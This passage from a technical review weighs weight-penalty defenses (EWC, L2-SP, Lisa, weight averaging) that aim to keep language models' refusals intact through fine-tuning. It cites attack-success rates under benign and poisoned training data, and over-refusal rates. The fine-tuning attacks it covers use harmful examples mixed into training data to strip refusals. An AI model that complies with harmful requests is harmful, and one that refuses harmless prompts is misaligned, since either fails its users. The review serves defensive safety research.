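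The value of $10^9$ greatly affected math after ordinary alignment but had no effect on it after the Vaccine method. The two kinds of alignment training may have produced Fisher values on different scales, which would explain the difference. This is also a reason to distrust the default of $10^9$ in the earlier comparison.

### Lisa's proximal term

Lisa, a defense that Alssum and colleagues used as a baseline, includes a penalty similar to L2-SP's. Bach and colleagues describe Lisa as separating training into different states with proximal regularization. A proximal term penalizes the distance from a reference set of weights and treats every weight alike, as L2-SP does. Unlike L2-SP, Lisa also trains the model on safety examples while it learns the new task, and this difference probably matters more than the penalty.

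With a tenth of the data poisoned, Lisa lowered ASR on math from 76.7% to 1.8%. One can get a rough idea of the proximal term's contribution from SafeInstr, another baseline in the same experiment, which simply mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data:

| Training on poisoned data | Math | Movie reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
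| Lisa | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

Adding safety examples accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Lisa was 4 points better than SafeInstr on math, 6 points better on code and no better on reviews. The two methods also use their safety examples differently, so the proximal term may not be responsible for even these few points. A small number of safety examples seems to provide most of the benefit. When Alssum and colleagues cut the number Lisa used from 250 to 50, its ASR on math rose only to 3.1%.

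The result doesn't carry over equally to other models. On math, Lisa's ASR was 0.6% for Gemma-2B but 19.5% for Mistral-7B.

### Weight averaging

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tried to keep a model close to its original weights without any safety data. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, on two harmless instruction collections, Dolly and Alpaca. They counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. The attack success rates were:

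| Training | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, original settings | 15.96 | 18.46 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 14.42 | 18.46 |
| Mixing in safety examples | 4.81 | 9.81 |
| Plain fine-tuning, best settings | 4.62 | 8.08 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70 | 3.08 |
| A-GEM | 0.58 | 2.31 |

Weight averaging did better than mixing in safety examples on both datasets. The method keeps a running average of the weights during training:

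$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t .$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after the latest step and $\eta$ the share kept from the old average. Kim and colleagues describe this moving average as a way to retain the original model's safety. Unlike L2-SP's anchor, which stays fixed, the average changes during training.

As written, the formula can't retain much of the original model. The figures in the table correspond to $\eta = 0.25$ in the paper's tests of different values. At that setting, the original weights make up a quarter of the average after one step and about a millionth after ten, and one pass over Dolly takes about 1,800 steps. The average would end up almost identical to the latest weights. Yet ASR varied strongly with $\eta$, from 10.19% at 0.01 to zero at 0.4. Updating the average every fifth step instead of every step raised ASR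 from 2.70% to 12.12%.

Perhaps the actual procedure pulls the model back harder than the formula suggests. If each step moved the weights a quarter of the way back to the original model, this update would be the penalty step of L2-SP with $c_i = 0.25$. But that pull would be so strong that, under a constant push from the new data, the model would never get further from its starting point than three ordinary steps. The experiment is good evidence that some form of averaging can protect refusals, but it doesn't establish that L2-SP would do the same.

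Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler, more interpretable kind of averaging, in which they mixed the fine-tuned weights with the original ones after training. An equal mixture lowered ASR while performance on ordinary instructions stayed fairly steady, though it is unclear from their wording whether ASR fell to less than 3% or by less than 3 points. This mixture moves every weight halfway back to the aligned checkpoint, so it resembles one large L2-SP step at the end of training. They also found that models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher ASRs, which is the relationship a uniform penalty relies on.

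### The nearest thing to a direct test of L2-SP

The $\ell_2$ penalty in the table may be L2-SP. Kim and colleagues list it among methods for preventing forgetting, and they mention the memory such methods need to store reference weights. A penalty toward zero would need no stored weights and would be an odd choice for preserving an old skill. However, they don't report the penalty's strength or the point it pulls toward in their comparison, so I can't confirm that it is L2-SP.

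If the penalty was L2-SP, which pulls weights toward their starting values, the result is discouraging. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 1.5 points on Dolly and didn't change on Alpaca, and the model became worse at following instructions on both. A uniform pull strong enough to interfere with learning should normally preserve some of the original behavior. Without results at other penalty strengths, we can't tell whether L2-SP protects refusals poorly or this setting was a poor choice. If the penalty pulled weights toward zero instead, the result isn't evidence about L2-SP.

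### Better training settings as a rival

The most important comparison in the same table involves no penalty. Kim and colleagues lowered ASR on Dolly from 15.96% to 4.62% by changing only the batch size, learning rate, number of gradient steps combined into each update and number of passes over the data. This was about as good as mixing in safety examples. ASR fell by more percentage points on two smaller models with about three billion weights each, from 63.5% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5 and from 49.0% to 18.3% on Phi-3.

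Smaller learning rates and larger batches were safer, and Kim and colleagues trained for longer to make up for the slower learning. LoRA also helped, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.72% on Dolly. Clipping large gradients reduced ASR to 9.62%, but Bach and colleagues found that clipping helped Qwen2.5-7B only slightly, reducing ASR from 36.7% to 31.2%. Huang and colleagues had found earlier that a higher learning rate made harmful data do more damage without improving accuracy on the new task.

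Tuning the settings offers limited protection against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that hide their harmful purpose, the best-tuned Llama model still gave harmful answers 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% under the original settings. Tuned Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 models still did so around 66% of the time. Weight averaging did better than tuning on Llama, at 37.3%, but slightly worse on Qwen2.5, at 70.6%. The choice of training data can matter as much as any of these methods. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of zero after training without special precautions on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction collection.

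These results make the published benefits of EWC harder to interpret. Alssum and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which Kim and colleagues consider high, and a batch size of only five for every task and model. Bach and colleagues also used a single set of training settings. LoRA usually tolerates higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so Alssum and colleagues' choices weren't necessarily bad. But if slower training alone would have lowered the ASR on math from 66.0% to EWC's 44.8% or below, a developer could have gotten the same benefit without the Fisher information.

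## Do they keep models helpful, and what do they cost the new task?

A weight penalty affects how much the model learns from the new data, how well it answers ordinary questions and how often it refuses harmless requests, as well as how often it refuses harmful ones. It limits learning by design, because the weight changes it restricts produce both the new skill and the damage to refusals. It should preserve ordinary helpfulness, which is part of the old behavior, if it protects the weights that helpfulness depends on. How often the fine-tuned model refuses harmless requests depends partly on how often the aligned checkpoint did, because the penalty pulls the model toward that behavior too.

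### The cost on math, movie reviews and code

Alssum and colleagues measured new-task accuracy in the same runs that gave their attack success rates on harmless data:

| Training | Math (%) | Movie reviews (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.8 | 95.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 23.8 | 92.2 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 22.8 | 90.4 | 14.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 20.4 | 94.5 | 18.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 22.0 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
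| A-GEM | 22.6 | 95.4 | 20.7 |

EWC had the highest math accuracy of any defense and the lowest code accuracy. It scored one point lower than plain fine-tuning on math, a difference of five problems out of 500 that could easily be chance. On movie reviews, the error rate rose from 4.6% to 7.8%. On the code test, HumanEval, the model solved 34 of 164 problems after plain fine-tuning and 14 with EWC. That difference is about three times its standard error, and accuracy fell similarly on a stricter version of the test, from 17.7% to 6.7%.

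The table has no row for the aligned model before fine-tuning, which makes even the math result hard to interpret. If that model solved 22% of the math problems, plain fine-tuning added 2.8 points and EWC lost more than a third of that gain. If it solved 5%, EWC lost about a twentieth of the gain.

Alssum and colleagues don't find the drop on code surprising, since EWC is known to have trouble balancing old and new skills. That doesn't explain why the drop was so much larger on code than on math. All three runs started from the same aligned checkpoint, so if they also used the same Fisher estimate and $\lambda$, they would have had the same penalty, and the difference would have to come from the tasks.

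The two-weight model shows one way this could happen. A weight with new-task curvature $h$ and penalty coefficient $c = \lambda F$ keeps a fraction $(c/(h+c))^2$ of its original new-task loss. With $c = 1$, that fraction is a quarter at $h = 1$, so the model achieves 75% of the possible improvement. At $h = 0.1$, it achieves only 17%. The same penalty can therefore allow most of the possible improvement on a task with steep gains and prevent most of it on a task whose gains are spread over many flat directions. Code may be the second kind of task. The code run also had twice as many examples as the math run, which gave its weights more steps to move away from the anchor, and the penalty's pull grows with distance.

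The Fisher values could also be responsible. Some of the weights most important for the aligned model's detailed refusals and helpful answers may also be needed for writing programs. A lower $\lambda$ would then recover some coding ability but also weaken the penalty on changing weights that matter for refusals. Without knowing $\lambda$ or the range of the Fisher values, we can't tell whether the penalty strength was badly chosen or the two skills really conflict.

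### A small cost over four tasks

Bach and colleagues found that EWC barely changed accuracy on the new task. Averaged over training, task accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 59.5% with EWC and 59.1% with plain fine-tuning. The corresponding figures were 46.2% and 46.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.0% and 54.2% on Qwen3-4B. The Qwen2.5 result is the most favorable to EWC in these experiments because the attack success rate also fell by more than half.

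These averages mix learning with remembering. After each stage, Bach and colleagues tested the model on math, medicine and reading comprehension and averaged the three scores, even if it hadn't yet trained on all of them. EWC changed that average by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | After math | After medicine | After reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.4 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
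| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.5 | +1.9 | +2.0 |

All three models scored slightly lower after math, and both Qwen models scored higher at the end. This could happen if the penalty slows learning a little and reduces later forgetting, but most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Bach and colleagues also report separate scores for each task, but not for EWC.

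The Qwen3 results suggest that the penalty was weak. With plain fine-tuning, math accuracy fell from 76.6% after training on math to 40.4% at the end. EWC raised the final three-task average by 2 points, or 6 points summed across the tasks. Even if the whole improvement was in math, EWC prevented only about a sixth of the 36-point loss. Training only on examples with moderate gradients left math accuracy at 61.8%. A penalty that barely protects earlier tasks should barely reduce performance on new ones, so the small reduction here doesn't show that a penalty strong enough to preserve refusals would reduce it as little.

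### General knowledge and truthfulness

Bach and colleagues also gave each model four tests of science, reading and common sense. EWC's scores were all within 0.6 points of those for plain fine-tuning. The other methods' scores were mostly close too, so fine-tuning probably did little damage for EWC to prevent.

The methods did differ on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Qwen2.5 scored 38.2% after plain fine-tuning, 38.1% with EWC and 42.5% with training examples selected for their moderate gradients. EWC also made little difference on the other two models, where selecting examples raised the score by more than three points. On Qwen2.5, EWC therefore protected refusals but not truthfulness, although developers usually train for both during alignment.

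EWC can preserve general ability when the penalty is strong enough and the Fisher information comes from questions that test that ability, as in the Gemma 2 experiment with Lithuanian text. But none of these tests measures how well a model handles ordinary requests. A model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test and still give users answers that are too short to be useful. The high-gradient examples that Bach and colleagues found in Dolly had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, and training on many such examples could make a model terse without changing its knowledge.

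### Hybrid Alignment Training

An earlier experiment used a modified EWC to keep a model good at following instructions while it learned human preferences. Developers usually teach these one after the other, and the second stage can undo some of the first. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, alternated between the two and added a penalty to each:

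1. Divide the instruction data and the preference data into $N$ parts each.
2. Train on the first part of the instruction data.
3. Record how far each group of weights moved, and convert the movement into an importance score.
4. Train on the first part of the preference data, with a penalty for moving away from the weights reached in step 2.
5. Continue with the next part of each dataset, always penalizing movement away from the result of the other kind of training.

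The importance of group $i$ is

$$F_i = F_{\max}\,\frac{e^{C_i}}{\sum_k e^{C_k}}, \qquad C_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j}\bigl(\theta_{i,j}^{\text{before}}-\theta_{i,j}^{\text{after}}\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of weights in the group and $F_{\max}$ sets the overall scale. The method adds up $C_i$ over all earlier parts of the same kind of data. All weights in a group get the same importance score, so the scores take almost no memory.

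Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In dialogue, they used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's answer or a reference answer was more helpful. The 13-billion-weight model won 64.3% of comparisons after ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) and 67.5% with the hybrid method. For summaries of Reddit posts, where they used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the hybrid method raised the win rate from 71.7% to 78.8%.

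Their ablation used the smaller model, dialogue and DPO:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 43.1 |
| Instructions, then preferences | 53.8 |
| Alternating, without the penalty | 54.8 |
| Penalty, without alternating | 56.9 |
| Alternating with the penalty | 60.1 |

The penalty seems to account for more of the improvement than the alternation does. But these win rates come from only 200 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues also used these prompts to choose $N$ and $F_{\max}$. On the 605 test prompts, the full method beat ordinary DPO by 3.9 points, about 1.4 standard errors if the two results were independent.

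Human raters gave the larger model a slightly higher overall score with the hybrid method than with DPO (7.96 against 7.84), but a slightly lower one for helpfulness (7.51 against 7.63). With reinforcement learning, ordinary preference training lowered fluency from 8.84 to 8.39 and raised the score for avoiding toxic content from 8.49 to 8.87. The hybrid method brought both scores almost exactly back to where they had started, at 8.80 and 8.48, which looks like the result of a pull toward the old model.

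### How close is this to EWC?

The importance score measures how far weights moved during instruction training, not how sensitive the model's outputs are to them, and a weight can be high on one measure and low on the other. A weight that was already well suited to following instructions may not have moved at all, yet its Fisher value would be high because changing it later could do serious damage. Another weight may have moved a long way because it has little effect on anything.

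The formula also has the problem that it gives every group almost exactly the same importance, whether its weights moved or not, because the weight changes are so small. In the dialogue experiment, training on 10,000 instructions took about 470 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. With Adam, a weight could have moved by roughly 0.005 at most, so $C_i$ could be at most about 0.00002, and its exponential at most about 1.00002. In the longer summarization runs, the same calculation gives differences of at most about 0.3%.

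If the code follows the printed formula, the method is effectively L2-SP. Llama-2-7B has roughly 300 weight matrices and vectors. If each counts as one group, an $F_{\max}$ of 50 gives every weight an importance of about 0.17. The result would then be evidence that a nearly uniform penalty on moving the weights can help a model keep one kind of alignment while it learns another.

Wang and colleagues also ran their alternating method with ordinary EWC. The win rate was 58.3%, compared with 58.1% for their own version, a difference of about one test prompt. As in the image-classifier experiments, the Fisher information added almost nothing. Computing and storing the real Fisher values raised training time from 1.26 to 1.64 times that of DPO, and memory from 61 to 74 gigabytes. But Wang and colleagues compared single runs and didn't test refusals, so a different penalty strength or a harder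 test might have shown a larger difference.

### Keeping a correction for bias with L2-SP

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of L2-SP on another trained behavior that developers want to keep, reduced bias in classifiers. Hate-speech classifiers often flag innocent sentences, such as "I am a Muslim," because they mention a group that hateful posts also mention. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa to rely less on words that name such groups, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on a different dataset without further bias correction. They did the same for toxicity classifiers that wrongly flag tweets in African American English.

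They compared plain fine-tuning with L2-SP and with freezing everything except the new final layer:

| Measure | Plain | L2-SP | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts: F1 score, higher is better | 49.9 | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Gab posts: uneven false alarms across groups, lower is better | 12.2 | 14.2 | 7.8 |
| Gab posts: innocent news sentences passed (%) | 75.3 | 71.9 | 84.5 |
| Stormfront posts: F1 score, higher is better | 56.4 | 55.8 | 47.3 |
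| Stormfront posts: uneven false alarms across groups, lower is better | 6.9 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Stormfront posts: innocent news sentences passed (%) | 81.2 | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| Tweets: accuracy (%) | 91.2 | 91.4 | 83.3 |
| Tweets: African American English passed (%) | 81.2 | 80.0 | 64.8 |

L2-SP didn't preserve the correction better than plain fine-tuning. It did slightly worse on four of the five bias measures in the table, though for the hate-speech classifiers the differences are no larger than expected between repeated runs. Jin and colleagues reached the same conclusion after trying penalty strengths from $10^{-6}$ to 100 in factors of ten, so a poorly chosen strength probably doesn't explain the result.

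Freezing is equivalent to an infinitely strong penalty, and it preserved the correction on Gab posts but made bias worse in the other two cases. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has too little flexibility and relies on simple, misleading associations. Even when every other weight stays at its corrected value, the new final layer can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. A chat model normally keeps its output layer during fine-tuning, so a strong enough penalty on all its weights preserves its old answers. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of replacing part of a model than about L2-SP's ability to preserve refusals.

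### Over-refusal

The main safety experiments with EWC don't show how it affects over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless prompts that look suspicious. Alssum and colleagues tested three other defenses for this, but not EWC, and Bach and colleagues didn't test for it. Kim and colleagues may have used L2-SP, but their safety results concern harmful prompts.

The three defenses that Alssum and colleagues did test give a hint of what to expect. After training on poisoned data, the models refused these shares of the harmless prompts:

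| Training | Math (%) | Movie reviews (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 14.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Lisa | 18.0 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

Lisa includes a uniform pull like L2-SP's, but that pull is probably not the main cause of its high refusal rate, because Dark Experience Replay has no such pull and refused almost as often. Both methods keep training on safety examples, which Alssum and colleagues think makes the models too sensitive to anything that looks harmful. They describe Dark Experience Replay's stored examples as all being unsafe prompts with refusals. Learning without Forgetting uses no safety examples and refused far less. EWC doesn't train on refusals during fine-tuning either, so it may also refuse less, but this is a conjecture.

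The aligned checkpoint may itself refuse too much. Bach and colleagues trained on Dolly first to reduce the models' excessive refusals. A penalty centered on a checkpoint that refuses too much would limit this improvement as well as any damage.

### How refusals can survive while helpfulness drifts

EWC could raise over-refusal above the checkpoint's rate if its Fisher information comes only from harmful prompts. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse by adding two signals. A suspicious word such as "kill" adds 3 to the refusal score $z$, and an innocent context, such as a frozen computer program, subtracts 6. The model refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so it refuses a harmful request containing "kill" 95% of the time and a question about how to kill a frozen program 5% of the time.

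The harmful prompts used to estimate the Fisher contain no innocent context. The weight for innocent context therefore has no effect on the model's answers to them, and its Fisher value is exactly zero. If fine-tuning lowers this weight from 6 to 3, the model refuses the question about the program half the time, but the EWC penalty is still zero. The model also still refuses 95% of harmful requests, so a test of attack success would not reveal the problem.

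L2-SP would resist the change, because it penalizes moving any weight from its starting value. EWC would too if the Fisher estimate included borderline prompts. On the question about the program, the weights for innocent context and for the suspicious word both have a Fisher value of 0.045.

*Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests matching the Fisher information to each behavior in robot navigation. A model with seven billion weights first learned to leave more room around people than around objects. It then learned to slow down or stop before a collision, using EWC with Fisher values from scenes without imminent danger. Performance in safe scenes fell by 3.6% with EWC and by 25% without it. EWC also helped the model keep distinguishing people from objects, but freezing some of the middle layers then weakened that ability slightly. Adding a second Fisher term, computed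 from matched scenes with a person or an object in the same place, brought accuracy back to 93%, compared with 96% before the second round of training. This had almost no effect on the model's new ability to avoid collisions.

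## Why can refusals disappear while the penalty stays small?

In the frozen program example, the model began refusing a harmless question while the EWC penalty stayed at zero. The penalty can also stay small when a model stops refusing harmful requests. Two of the reasons are errors in estimating the Fisher. The empirical Fisher is close to zero for confident refusals, and the diagonal Fisher leaves out interactions between weights. Other failures would remain even if the developer had measured the Fisher perfectly at the aligned checkpoint.

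### Small changes can end a refusal

EWC limits the average change in the model's output probabilities, but a small change can be enough to end a refusal. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability 0.55, so under greedy decoding it always refuses. If fine-tuning lowers that probability to 0.45, the model always complies, but the KL divergence is only 0.02. Lowering the refusal probability for another request from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.07, although the model still refuses. EWC's approximation gives about 0.02 for the first change and 0.03 for the second, so it also penalizes the harmless change more.

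Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that a model can lose a behavior while staying close to its starting weights. They trained a 12.6-million-weight transformer (the network design behind most language models) on 16-symbol sequences from an artificial grammar. The grammar has four levels, and in the main experiment every symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways at each level. They deleted half of these expansions and fine-tuned the model on sequences built from the rest. The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, but it could still interpret them when they appeared earlier in a sequence and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

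Decoupled L2-SP did not slow the first change. At every strength tested, the deleted expansions disappeared on the same schedule and stayed rare, though they were slightly more common under stronger penalties. The penalty did delay the second change, and when it was strong enough, the model kept its internal representations of the deleted expansions for the whole run.

Tests at three learning rates suggest why. The time until the model stopped producing the deleted expansions was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if the gradient kept pushing the weights in the same direction. The time until it stopped understanding them was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which fits an accumulation of random noise in the updates. A pull toward the starting weights can contain noise, because noise has no preferred direction, but it only determines how far a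 steady gradient moves the weights before the two balance.

None of these penalties could have acted in time, because each alone would have taken far longer to bring the weights back than the model took to drop the deleted expansions. The later failure to restore the expansions probably has to do with Adam. Under Adam, a steady gradient moves a weight by about $\eta$ per step, and the decoupled pull returns it by $\eta\lambda$ times its distance from the anchor, so the two balance at a distance of about $1/\lambda$. Limiting a weight's movement to 0.001 would therefore require a $\lambda$ of about 1,000. The experiment is good evidence that a moderate L2-SP penalty can preserve a model's knowledge without preserving its behavior, but a much stronger penalty might have done better.

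Luo and colleagues saw the same two stages in a 34-million-weight model trained on mixed English and French text, though they didn't test the L2-SP penalty. The model stopped writing French within 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning. At its learning rate, no weight could have moved by more than about 0.006 in that time. Retraining on both languages restored its French almost immediately if it began at that point, but much more slowly if it began after 1,000 steps. In larger coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the two stages appeared only in some cases.

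None of these models had learned to refuse anything. The grammar experiment also directly trained the model to drop the deleted expansions, because every training sequence used a different expansion where a deleted one could have appeared. Math problems contain no harmful requests, so training on them may weaken refusals less consistently. General instructions may be closer to the grammar experiment, since every example trains the model to comply. However, Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples restored refusals, which suggests a similar first stage in chat models. If so, L2-SP might help keep refusals easy to restore, even if it can't keep them from disappearing.

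### Fine-tuning finds the sensitive directions

L2-SP would be much safer if fine-tuning moved the weights at random. On average, a random change to seven billion weights would put only about one part in 700 million of its squared length into any given set of ten sensitive directions.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured how far real updates are from random. They computed the curvature of the old task's loss, trained on a new task without protection against forgetting, and checked how much of the update lay along the most sharply curved directions. Nearly 10% of it lay in the top 0.06% of directions, about 170 times the share expected by chance. Random changes to the weights caused negligible forgetting.

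Their formula for the damage separates its three causes:

$$\text{rise in old loss} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha\,\|\delta\|^2\,\bar h .$$

Here $\|\delta\|^2$ is the squared length of the update, $\bar h$ is the average curvature over all directions, and $\alpha$ measures how concentrated the update is in sharply curved directions. $\alpha$ is about 1 for a random update, but it was on the order of 1,000 in the experiments. L2-SP penalizes only $\|\delta\|^2$, so one update could do a thousand times as much damage as another with the same penalty.

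This can happen even when the old and new data are dissimilar, as the effect persisted when the first task was recognizing photographs and the second was labeling movie reviews. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weight matrices, where training on the old task leaves a few dominant directions. Forward signals and backward gradients both pass through these matrices, which steers new updates toward the directions the old task depends on. They prove a version of this for deep networks without nonlinear units.

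This is strong evidence of a weakness in L2-SP, though it comes from image and text classifiers, not from refusals. EWC with a full Fisher matrix has less of this problem because it would heavily penalize movement in these directions. Diagonal EWC is somewhere in between because it can account for a sensitive direction only through the individual weights involved.

### Can a safe update turn into a dangerous one?

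Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that fine-tuning can start in a harmless direction and then curve into a sensitive one. In the simplest version of their theory, the aligned model's answers match the ideal distribution exactly, which makes the damage approximately $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$. They also assume gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no noise. Three more conditions make up what they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

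1. A few directions contain nearly all of the Fisher information for the aligned behavior.
2. The new task's gradient initially has almost no component in those directions.
3. The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training toward them.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the new loss at the start and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

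$$\delta(t) = -t\,g + \tfrac12 t^2 H g + \dots$$

The first term avoids the sensitive directions but the second doesn't, so movement in those directions grows as $t^2$. The damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as $t^4$, and training for twice as long does 16 times the damage.

As a simple example, suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, that both start at zero. The new loss is $-x - xy$, and the old task depends only on $y$, with a Fisher value of 100. At first, training on the new task changes only $x$. As $x$ grows, raising $y$ also lowers the new loss, so $y$ reaches about $\tfrac12t^2$ after training time $t$. The old loss has risen by 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$ and by 0.02 at $t = 0.2$.

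The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the bound as written doesn't guarantee any damage. The law does hold in the two-weight model, which has no such error term. Springer and colleagues didn't test the law experimentally or measure the second and third conditions. In the image experiments, updates favored sensitive directions from the first steps, so the second condition may often be false. Refusals would then be at risk sooner than the theory predicts.

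Springer and colleagues use the theory to criticize defenses that remove the dangerous part of an update. Whether it also applies to EWC depends on when the constraint acts. These are the results for the two-weight model at $t = 1$:

| Constraint | $x$ | $y$ | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.54 | 14.7 |
| Sensitive part removed from the first gradient only | 1.18 | 0.54 | 14.7 |
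| L2-SP throughout, strength 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| EWC throughout, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The one-time constraint has no effect because the first gradient has no sensitive part to remove. EWC starts to pull $y$ back as soon as it moves, and holds it to about a hundredth of $x$ while leaving $x$ free to change. L2-SP gives the same protection but prevents most of the learning. The theory is therefore an argument against checking an update only at the start, but not against a penalty that acts throughout training, as long as the penalty's Fisher values stay accurate.

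### The Fisher values go out of date

EWC computes the Fisher once, at the aligned checkpoint, but a weight that is unimportant there may become important as other weights change. Suppose the refusal score is $z = 3 - uv$, where the weights $u$ and $v$ both start at zero. Changing either weight alone has no effect, so both Fisher values are zero. If both weights move to 2, the score falls to −1 and the refusal probability drops from 95% to 27%, while the EWC penalty stays at zero. Recomputing the Fisher when $u$ had reached 2 and $v$ was still zero would have given $v$ a value of 0.18. L2-SP would have penalized both movements from the start.

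Springer and colleagues give a limit on how far the sensitive directions can turn, proportional to the distance from the checkpoint. A penalty that keeps the weights close therefore also helps keep its Fisher values accurate. But the limit is useful only if there is a clear gap between the Fisher information in the sensitive directions and in the rest. The example with $u$ and $v$ has no such gap, and nobody knows the relevant constants for a chat model.

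The clearest evidence from chat models comes from an overlap score, $\delta^{\top}F\delta$, which is twice the damage that the second-order formula predicts. The score was calculated for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B after fine-tuning on seven datasets, using a compressed Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. An AI judge rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. When all the weights were trained, higher overlap generally went with more harmful answers.

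The exception is a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers selected as likely to break safety. Training on them raised Llama's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70, slightly more than training on bad medical advice did, but their overlap scores were not clearly different from those of the benign datasets. With LoRA, overlap did not reliably predict harm for any type of data. A penalty based on the same Fisher matrix would have stayed small in some of the runs that badly damaged safety.

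Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA creates new dominant directions in the weights, which would make the original Fisher values stale and less reliable. They also mention errors from the compression. Their evidence that there are few sensitive directions is weaker than it looks, because they estimated each matrix from 100 completions. If each completion contributed one gradient, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues could be above zero, regardless of the model.

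de Haan and colleagues also suspect that stored Fisher values go stale. In their small digit network, they compared a full Fisher penalty with their own method, which recovers the interactions between weights from the network's current activity. Loss on the old digits rose about equally under both, but accuracy fell less with the new method. The two methods differ in other ways as well, so this is only weak support.

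### When the data rewards harmful answers

With harmless data, the loss on the new task may not depend on the weights behind refusals at all. Even a weak penalty would then eventually return those weights to the anchor, whereas poisoned data keeps pushing them away from it.

Suppose a single weight controls the refusal score, which starts at 3, and the harmless examples don't depend on it. A share $q$ of the training data consists of harmful requests with compliant answers. If the weight lowers the score by $\delta$ and the model then refuses with probability $p$, training settles where

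$$q\,p = \lambda F \delta .$$

The left side is the push from the poisoned examples and the right side is the pull of the penalty. With the true Fisher value of 0.045, the model ends up refusing this share of harmful requests:

| λ | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 78% | 59% |
| 10 | 94% | 93% |

Doubling the poisoned share has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. In this example, a large enough $\lambda$ protects refusals without impairing any useful skill, because none depends on the weight. In a real model, the same increase would also restrict weights that must change for the model to learn the new task.

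Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, tested several defenses by mixing harmful examples into movie reviews and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. They didn't include EWC or L2-SP, but they did include Lisa, which combines a uniform pull with safety examples. AsFT, another defense in the table, keeps updates close to directions associated with alignment. The figures are the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful prompts:

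| Training | 5% poisoned | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 72.7 | 78.9 | 74.9 | 82.0 |
| Lisa | 61.1 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 72.2 |
| SafeInstr | 26.8 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| AsFT | 38.5 | 39.9 | 43.6 | 45.8 |
| CWAC (their method) | 10.5 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 30.8 |

Lisa lowered the rate by only 7 to 15 points, compared with 21 points in their test on clean reviews. Alssum and colleagues got a much better result with Lisa, 6.6% with a tenth of the reviews poisoned, but they used a different aligned model and judge. It is therefore hard to say how well Lisa works, and neither experiment measures the effect of its uniform pull separately.

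### Which repairs have researchers tried?

The tests may have used poor versions of the penalties. A better Fisher estimate should help when fine-tuning moves the weights in sensitive directions or the stored values become outdated. The full Fisher helped in the digit network, and re-estimation helped SafeAnchor, although SafeAnchor blocks gradients instead of using EWC. But K-FAC did no better than the diagonal Fisher in the LoRA experiments of Sliwa and colleagues.

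A larger $\lambda$ can prevent any damage that requires moving weights the penalty covers, but it can't protect a weight whose Fisher value is zero. When Huang and colleagues tried stronger penalties while fine-tuning on poisoned data, only the strongest prevented the damage on both tasks, and it left the model barely able to label movie reviews.

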